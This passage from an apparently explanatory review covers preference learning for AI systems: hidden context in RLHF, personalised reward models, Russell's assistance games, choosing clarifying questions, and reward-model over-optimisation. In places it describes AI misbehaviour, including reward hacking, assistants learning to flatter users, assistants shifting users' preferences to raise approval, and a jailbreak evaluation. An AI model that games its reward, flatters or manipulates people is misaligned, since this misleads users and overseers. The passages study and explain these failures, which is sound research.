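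The 60% could also make A win again by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions, so they should only approximate the Borda count.

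Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every option, as it might when people are just inattentive. Otherwise, the Borda count replaces each person's benefit with a percentile, the share of options that the person likes less. A disastrous answer and a mildly annoying one can then count the same if each ranks last for someone. This underweights the students who need the grant, though it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

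### Learning a spread of rewards

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. One version outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, like the variance-predicting heads that measure noise in judgments. Another divides the range of rewards into fixed levels and gives each level a probability. Training can detect a wide spread because an answer that some people love and others hate beats good answers and loses to poor ones more often than its average reward suggests. The spread is aleatoric uncertainty, so it remains even with unlimited data.

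The main experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers removed the labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each jailbreak, they paired a safe answer with a harmful one and checked which scored higher. The cautious scores in the table are the values that an answer's reward has only a 1% chance of falling below.

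| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
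| Fixed levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helps by favoring a refusal over a harmful answer with a higher average score. Suppose the harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because raters judging helpfulness liked it and raters judging harm did not. If the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its cautious score is −0.16, against −2.65 for the harmful answer.

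The new models did worse than the standard one when they used their average scores, so the whole improvement came from caution. The experiment also tested only which of two given answers the reward model scored higher, and did not train a chatbot on the result. The method was more clearly successful at detecting disagreement. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A developer could use such a drop to find answers that need a closer look. The method still can't measure how much each side cares. In the first example, it might show that A is divisive, but it couldn't reliably show that the losses are ten times the gains.

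### Reward models for one person

If the problem is that the reward model ignores who is choosing, an obvious remedy is to include that information. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a simple case in which one user prefers formal answers, another prefers casual ones, and a shared reward model scores the two styles about equally, satisfying neither user.

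A shared reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons or more, but few people would make more than a few dozen for their own assistant. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, divide earlier methods for personalizing reward models into two groups. Some give one shared network extra information about the user, such as a description or a few past choices, and are limited by the quality of that information. Others train separate weights for each user, which tend to fit a handful of comparisons too closely and fail on new ones.

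Cai and colleagues reduce what the system has to learn about each person. The reward for user i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

where everyone shares the base functions φ and only the weights w are personal. Suppose one base function measures formality and another brevity. A formal answer scores (3, 1) and a casual one (1, 2). A user with weights (1, 0.2) gives them 3.2 and 1.4, while a user with weights (−1, 0.2) gives them −2.8 and −0.6. The system needs only two numbers to serve a new user.

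It also learns the starting values of those weights. For each training user, it adjusts the weights on a few comparisons, tests them on that user's other comparisons, and then shifts the shared starting values so that the same few steps would have worked better. It gives extra influence to users whose preferences it predicts badly. The starting values work much like a prior learned from other people, so someone unlike those people will need more comparisons to move away from it. *PerSPL* (2026) uses more data for each person by also training on answers that the user never compared with anything, with labels predicted by the system.

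The measured gains are uneven. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted covered. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. On these personal criteria, human raters gave the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. They rated both highly on general quality, though the second slightly lower.

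The best reward model on this test was Gemini 3 Flash, with accuracies between 72% and 76%. It had the unusual advantage of having written the answers, but it received no information about the user, so its score shows how accurate a model can be using only general taste.

Ma and colleagues also tested four personalised methods built on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A plain Bradley–Terry model built on the same Llama model scored between 58% and 61%. Compared with that baseline, two methods that predict a user's preferences from a few examples gained 6 to 10 percentage points on lifestyle and society but lost up to one point on the arts. SynthesizeMe, a method from 2025, gained about one point, and the fourth method did no better than guessing. The test has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally use several. A general Skywork reward model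 of the same size, with no information about the user, beat all four on two of the three subjects and nearly tied with the best on the third. For these questions, better general training helped at least as much as personalisation.

Comparisons may not be the best source of personal information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranked candidate texts without comparisons, using a profile of each user's past content, such as product reviews. On three datasets, its method matched, within noise, one of the two better methods from Ma and colleagues' test, and scored about 0.005 lower than the other on a measure of overlap with a reference text. This fits Russell's broad view of behaviour as evidence of preferences, although overlap with a reference text is a weak test of user satisfaction.

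Personalisation reduces privacy, because someone has to store a record of what each person asked, wrote or chose. It may also encourage flattery. If a user tends to pick answers that agree with him, his personal weights will reward agreement. In his comparisons, a preference for being told he is right looks the same as a preference for formal prose, and learning either would improve the reward model's score on a test of how well it predicts his choices. A shared model also learns to flatter if most raters like flattery, but it at least averages out the opinions on which they differ.

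### Russell's answer for many people

Russell's proposal resembles personalised reward modelling for billions of people. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, had argued in an essay that people have no single set of values to give a machine. As Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell agreed and replied that he had never proposed a single set. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with billions of separate models, and notes that Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. The comparison also illustrates the loss of privacy this could involve. A machine could then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, the numbers that measure how much they value each outcome. An action that affected only one country would reflect what people there want. Where preferences conflict, Russell says, any decision-maker has to make trade-offs.

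The usual argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If the machine and all the people have preferences consistent enough to express as expected utility, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then it must maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. If they don't, the weights move towards the people whose predictions come true, according to slides of a talk by Russell published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). For example, if two people start with equal weights, and one gave rain a probability of 80% and the other 20%, rain shifts the weights to 80 and 20. Both can accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

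In the example of A and B, a sum with equal weights correctly picks B. But computing that sum requires knowing, on a common scale, that one group loses 10 while the other gains 1. Pooled comparisons don't contain that information, and billions of separate reward models wouldn't either, because each would have its own zero point and units.

People also have a reason to misrepresent how strong their preferences are. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being with feelings so intense that a machine maximising total utility would give it nearly everything. He says people may pretend to be utility monsters even if none exist. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, including Russell, study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) by adding more humans to the assistance game. The robot maximises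 the sum of everyone's rewards, but each human maximises only their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that people can manipulate any acceptable way of combining their demonstrations. The methods they can't manipulate allow only two outcomes, let one person decide, or use a lottery to choose among such rules.

Manipulation can be easy. Suppose a robot sets the heating in a shared building to the average of three people's settings at home. Two of them choose 18 degrees and the third wants 21. If the third sets her heating to 27 for the day, the average becomes 21, the temperature she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration for a widely used family of learning algorithms.

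They also found a partial remedy, learning from actions that matter to the people taking them. The third person has to spend a day at 27 degrees to get her way. If people care enough about the direct results of their own actions, compared with what the robot does later, everyone does best by acting honestly. In a simple vote among three options by three people, giving the direct results as much importance as the robot's choice cuts the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. RLHF lacks this protection because rating two chatbot answers has almost no direct result for the rater. Users who want to change a product have a reason to lie, although paid raters may have little.

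Russell also leaves open whether machines should ignore sadism, envy and malice. He doubts that anyone would buy an impartial robot, since it might tell its hungry owner that people in Somalia need its help more. According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, giving everyone a loyal machine instead would favour selfish people. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, for instance, her machine might make Ivan even later. Russell expects capable machines to find loopholes in laws against such behaviour. Shah is less worried, because other people could use their own capable machines to detect and punish it.

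### Preferences that change

One person's preferences can also conflict over time. In 2022, Russell asked whether a machine should help a person as she was that year, as she would be in 2035, or some average of the two. Serving only her present preferences might stop her from acquiring new tastes, but serving her later preferences gives the machine an incentive to influence them. For example, if it could either satisfy her current tastes to a level of 6 or gradually shift her towards tastes it could satisfy to a level of 9, an objective based on her later satisfaction would favor changing her tastes.

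Russell thinks algorithms have already changed people's preferences on a small scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make people more predictable. A reward model that keeps learning from its users could have the same problem without anyone intending it. The assistant influences what people like, their new judgments retrain the reward model, and measured approval rises. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell from satisfied expressed preferences whether a system respects people's agency or gets their approval by changing what they want.

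Changes in preferences are easier to handle when people are only discovering what they like. A machine can then aim for what they would want if they were better informed, as in Chan and colleagues' work on people who are still learning. *Human Compatible* suggests also learning people's preferences about how their preferences should change. Someone might welcome learning to enjoy opera from a friend but object to becoming dependent on a game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this settles the hard cases, in which a person's preferences, and perhaps also her views about acceptable change, have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment.

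### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that machines should not aim at preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those values and reasons. When values conflict, a person may have no preference. They also argue that RLHF learns raters' judgments of how good an answer is for its kind, rather than what raters want. A rater can say which answer follows the instructions better without wanting that answer, much as a judge at a dog show may pick a dog she would never own.

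Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should instead meet standards suited to their roles. A good assistant would stay unsure about its user's preferences, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. They add that no company or government has an incentive to build a machine that impartially serves all of humanity, whereas parties with different interests can often agree on rules.

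One possible reply starts from Russell's definition of preferences as people's "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which cover everything they care about, including fairness, other people and what they themselves become. Someone who would enjoy the copied stories may still prefer a future in which authors get paid. On this reading, the copyright case shows that developers asked users too narrow a question, and the ratings were only evidence about users' preferences. An assistant that follows role standards would also need to learn about preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must still learn what each user wants, and where people can't agree, they suggest using the standards that people would agree to. Predicting such an agreement requires a model of what each side wants.

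The reply works better for Russell's definition than for reward models, which learn from the narrow judgments that the critique describes. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing preferences. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a teacher and becoming a musician. An extra $100 a year for teaching probably wouldn't settle it, though it would if the two careers were equal for her. No single score can represent her position, because it has to rank one career above the other or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such cases with several scores or a range, and having the assistant help her choose without claiming to know which career is better.

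## Deciding which questions to ask people

A system that can measure its uncertainty about a reward can use that uncertainty to choose questions. During training, it can pick the comparisons that people should label. After deployment, an assistant has to decide whether to ask what an unclear request means or act on its best guess. In both cases, the system has to weigh what an answer would change against the human time the question takes. Users' answers also supply the run-time information about preferences that Russell's proposal needs.

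### Choosing comparisons to label

Many comparisons in ordinary RLHF teach the reward model very little. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The person's choice reveals almost nothing about what makes an answer right if the two answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but much more if they are "positive" and "Neutral."

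A system with several reward models can find informative pairs for people to compare by checking where the models' predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with an ensemble of three reward networks. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most.

Another rule picks the pair with the highest information gain, which is how much the person's choice should reduce uncertainty about the reward model:

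information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

As before, p is one model's probability that the person chooses the first item, and p̄ is the average of p over the models. The entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 0 bits when the choice is certain and 1 bit when both items are equally likely to be chosen. Subtracting the average of H(p) from H(p̄) removes the aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose two models give probabilities of 1% and 21% that a person will prefer the first option in one pair, and 40% and 60% in another. The variance between the predictions is the same for both pairs, so a rule that measures disagreement by variance ranks them equally. But the expected information gain is about 0.09 bits for the first pair and only 0.03 for the second. Both models predict that the choice in the second pair is close to even, so one answer does little to show which model is right.

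Disagreement and information gain can both waste questions on answers the assistant would never give. Suppose ten reward models score four answers. Six rank A first and four rank B first. All ten put C and D at the bottom, but they disagree sharply about which is worse. Both rules might favour asking about C and D. Double Thompson sampling instead draws a reward model at random from the posterior and takes its highest-scoring answer, then keeps drawing until a model ranks a different answer first. Here it would select A and B for comparison, and the person's choice could change what the assistant writes.

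### How many labels this saves

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used simulated judgments to compare choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random. The results were mixed, and choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by their expected value instead.

Better estimates of uncertainty helped in later work on simulated robots and mazes. Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF, their Kalman-filter method, against four other methods on 12 control tasks, using 60 comparisons for each task. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

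However, policies trained on the different reward models ended up performing about equally well, so PreferenceEKF's advantage in learning from few comparisons did not lead to better behaviour. The main experiments also used simulated judgments based on a single reward function. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many human annotators, none of the methods predicted the labels well. They think this is because the annotators had different preferences, which a single bell-curve posterior represents poorly.

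Some experiments with language models have found much larger savings. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 answers to each prompt, and compared four ways of choosing two of them for labelling. A reward model built on a larger Gemini model stood in for the human raters. To measure progress, the researchers took the answer that the learned reward model scored highest among 100 and checked how often the simulated rater preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

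Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than random selection. It also beat a rule that picked the pair with the most disagreement, and one that favoured high-scoring answers without accounting for uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the disagreement rule did worse because it used questions on answers that there was already good reason to reject.

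Asghari and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, then trained the policy as well as the reward model. A Gemma model with nine billion weights wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the system picked the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward heads disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as standard RLHF did with 200,000. Choosing pairs by disagreement may have worked better here than in 2024 because the policy kept improving, so fewer questions were wasted on poor answers.

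Part of the tenfold saving came from updating the models while collecting comparisons. The standard version collected all its comparisons on answers from the starting policy, whereas the new one updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. With these updates, even randomly chosen pairs did much better than the standard version, though not as well as pairs chosen by disagreement. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends their curves far beyond the data. The raters were again simulated, by a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

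Some studies have found no benefit from selecting questions. Gleave and Irving found none when they chose questions by how much the models in their ensembles disagreed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained chatbots of up to seven billion weights with direct preference optimisation, using AI judges, and found no significant advantage over random selection. The selection rule they tested made each round of training take about 20 times as long. They suggest that pretrained models need only modest adjustment and that a chatbot's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

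Their rule did help when training was unstable. With random pairs, a small Gemma model trained on harmlessness lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard tests under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. It lost almost nothing with active selection. The rule chose prompts where the chatbot's answers were least predictable, then pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap often means the model already rates one answer as clearly better, so this study is weak evidence against choosing questions by disagreement between reward models.

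Using fewer labels helps only if the resulting reward model picks good answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested this by having reward models choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Its selection method did better than earlier ones, but its gain over D-optimal design was smaller. D-optimal design is a classical statistical rule that picks comparisons to reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights.

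Whether selection is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the source of the labels. Using twenty times as much computing may be justified if it saves a specialist's time, but it makes little sense if another language model can label every pair cheaply.

### What a question is worth

Christiano and colleagues' suggestion of choosing questions by their expected value comes from decision theory, where researchers worked out the value of information in the 1960s. For an assistant deciding whether to ask its user something, it is

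value of asking = (average reward of the best action after the answer) − (expected reward of the best action now).

The average is over the answers the user might give. Ignoring the time and attention the question takes from the user, the value can't be negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The assistant should ask the question when the value outweighs that time and attention.

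Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table at "the Italian place" and there are two nearby. The right restaurant has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. If both are equally likely, guessing has an expected value of 0.5, while asking guarantees 1. Asking therefore adds 0.5, so the assistant should ask if the burden of asking is less than that. If the user's past bookings make the assistant 90% confident which restaurant they mean, guessing has an expected value of 0.9, and the assistant should ask only if the burden is less than 0.1.

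The consequences of a wrong guess can matter as much as confidence. In this example, a correct booking is worth 1 and a guess has an even chance of being right. If the user can easily correct a wrong booking, leaving it worth 0.8, guessing averages 0.9, so asking first is better only if it reduces the value by less than 0.1. If the user would lose a deposit, making a wrong booking worth −1, guessing averages 0, so asking first is better as long as it reduces the value by less than 1.

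| Result of a wrong guess | Asking pays below this cost at 50% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No table (reward 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The user corrects it at a cost of 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The user loses a deposit (reward −1) | 1 | 0.2 |

A fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to decide when to ask, because some mistakes are worse than others. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, the assistant should ask even at 90% confidence when a deposit is at stake, but should guess at 50% confidence when the user can easily correct a wrong guess.

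Value of information also differs from information gain. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If each question has two equally likely answers, each provides one bit of information. But if the picture is for a furniture advertisement, getting the table right might be worth 0.8 and the food 0.1. Without asking, the assistant would guess each correctly half the time, so the question about the table is worth 0.4 and the one about food 0.05.

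### A conversation as an assistance game

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation in an assistant built on a language model. Its method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the hidden θ is an ordinary-language description of what the user wants. The shared reward rises with how well the final result fits θ and falls with the user's burden of reading questions, answering them and dealing with wrong actions.

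Nobody can list every possible θ in ordinary language, so at each turn a language model proposes a few plausible ones and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR uses these scores as its belief. The language model also drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the answers that users with different intents would give, revises the belief and estimates how good the next action would be. If the user could correct a mistake, it simulates the corrections too. REVOIR asks its best question only if asking has a higher net expected value than acting immediately.

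One test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant cooks meals to suit a user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR received examples of other users' preferences but no extra training. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, using one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

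Another test, on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model and no way for users to correct wrong answers, methods based on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked users 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions. In a comparison using a smaller Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

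Thinking longer did not lead ordinary reasoning models to ask more clarifying questions. Above a low setting for reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that these models used most of the extra computation to compose a better answer and little of it to check whether they had understood the question.

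REVOIR keeps learning about preferences while it works, as Russell's proposal requires, using existing language models. But it depends on a language model to score how well each action would satisfy each possible intent. It accounts for uncertainty about which intent is right but treats those scores as correct. The users in these tests were also language models, though in 72 of 89 cases human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

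REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Suppose a task has two unknown details, each with two equally likely values, and the result is worth 1 only if both are right. Acting immediately earns 0.25 on average. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.3, asking about one detail and guessing the other earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average, so a method that looks one question ahead won't ask, even though asking both questions would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

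### Training assistants to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argued that training on ratings of single replies makes models less likely to ask clarifying questions, a problem that REVOIR works around. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and a rater who has one in mind gives 1 to a right guess, 0 to a wrong one and 0.3 to a clarifying question. Guessing averages 0.5, so training favours it over asking, even though the question would have led to a perfect answer on the next turn. If the reward depended on the whole conversation, with 0.1 subtracted for the question, asking would earn 0.9.

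*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also argues that existing training mainly teaches language models to answer questions and teaches them little about when to ask. Several recent methods address this by simulating the user's response and rewarding the assistant based on what follows.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, reward an assistant with

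reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer).

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the assistant is told the penalties α and β at the start. A question that would raise expected accuracy by 10 points is worth asking if the penalty is 2 points, but not if it is 20. The assistant can also answer more than one interpretation of a request. For example, if someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, it can give separate totals for the men's and women's teams, which makes sense if the penalty for extra words is small.

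The researchers trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2 as the assistant, while another played a user with a particular interpretation of each question in mind. Training only on the highest-scoring conversations would have rewarded lucky guesses, so they averaged the reward over all interpretations to find the best sequence of actions for each question, then trained the assistant on good examples of that sequence.

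This table shows how often each model asked for clarification on a set of questions, about two-thirds of them ambiguous.

| Price of a question | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties absent from its training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same objective in its instructions, instead asked more. Gemini 3 Flash responded in the right direction, but less strongly than the trained model. Including the penalty in a model's instructions is evidently not enough to make the model act on it reliably.

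Deng and colleagues reward a question by how much the answer raises the log probability that a language model gives to the user's true goal. If the model doesn't ask, it gets zero reward. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because a more forthcoming user would let the model get rewarded for vague ones. Adding a small model trained this way to five customer-service agents raised their success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

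They also tried using a language model's rating of each question's quality as the reward. With one agent, this did equally well on shopping tasks like those in training but much worse on unfamiliar airline tasks (8.0% success compared with 17.3%). A question the judge rates highly may not get the information the agent needs.

M R and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that such training helps real people. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. An assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B could ask a simulated user questions before writing a description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask any questions, training made almost no difference,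 so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs with help from the original or the trained assistant. They could stop answering questions whenever they liked. The trained assistant produced images closer to the targets, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with it, compared with 4.90 with the original. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people gave longer replies, so they exchanged more words with it overall, but they finished in an average of 440 seconds instead of 534.

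The assistant did not learn when to stop asking questions because it never had to decide that during training. It always had one question for each missing detail, unless the user stopped early. When it could choose how many questions to ask simulated users, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

Asking is also easier in the photograph task than it often is in real life. Participants had the target in front of them and could look up every answer, much like the human in the basic assistance game, who knows θ. Someone commissioning an original picture may not have decided what wood the table should be, and asking her may lead her to form a new preference.

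## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Better questions make a reward model more accurate but never perfect. Training a policy against it magnifies the remaining errors, because a search for the highest score finds both good answers and answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose a chatbot writes five answers to a question and a reward model scores them with errors that average zero.

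| Answer | True reward | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

An answer chosen at random would be worth 1.0 on average. B has the highest score and is worth 1.4, so using the reward model helps. But A is better than B, and B ranked first partly because the reward model overestimated its value the most, by 1.0.

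Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for the simplest case, where true rewards and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero:

expected true reward = score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true rewards and E is the variance of the errors. If both are 1, on average half of any high score is error. The best-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true reward of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the overestimate and the true reward both roughly double.

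Anyone who knew both variances could correct the scores by halving them. The correction can change which answer ranks first if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose V is 1, one answer scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Their expected true rewards are 1.6 and 0.6, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice. A robot in Russell's assistance game makes this kind of correction when it averages over its posterior. Training a policy on a standard reward model, which outputs only the scores, will favour the answer that scores 3.

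Independent bell-curve errors make true reward rise more slowly than the score, but they never make it fall. True reward falls only if the errors are largest among the answers the search selects. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers perfectly, and their true rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, though its true reward is −2.

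| Answers to choose from | Chance that one contains the trick | Average true reward of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 |

This reward model scores 99.9% of answers correctly, so it would look nearly perfect on an ordinary accuracy test. Using it to choose an answer works well when there are 100 to choose from, but is slightly worse than choosing at random when there are 1,000.

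Some errors in a learned reward do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so this error is harmless however strong the selection. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that as optimisation increases, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

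### True reward rises, then falls

Over-optimisation means raising the score on a learned reward past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Measuring it with human raters would take very many judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion weights in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured true reward with the large one.

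They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. True reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Under best-of-N, true reward rises almost in proportion to d at first and peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. By the time d reaches 4, all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict the results with up to 60,000, and the predictions were accurate.

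Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) think most of the fall in true reward comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped being useful. True reward fell more slowly with larger reward models. Larger policies started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but they did not over-optimise more.

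In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the KL penalty only made it stop sooner, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

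Training a chatbot directly on comparisons does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

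Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if a and b stay the same in every round, splitting the same total movement into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which Wolf and colleagues also found that each further round added less.

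### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more data gave higher true reward after that. But they found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may have, then the gain in true reward grows as

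√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of K and log M limits how much the policy can improve. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned from the comparisons. If log M is small, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The theory treats optimisation as choosing from a large collection of possible responses. Each has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each has a probability p of being a suitable answer to any given prompt. The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

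σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has one argument for K and another for M. For K, they use a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. For rewards on a bell curve, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and therefore gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

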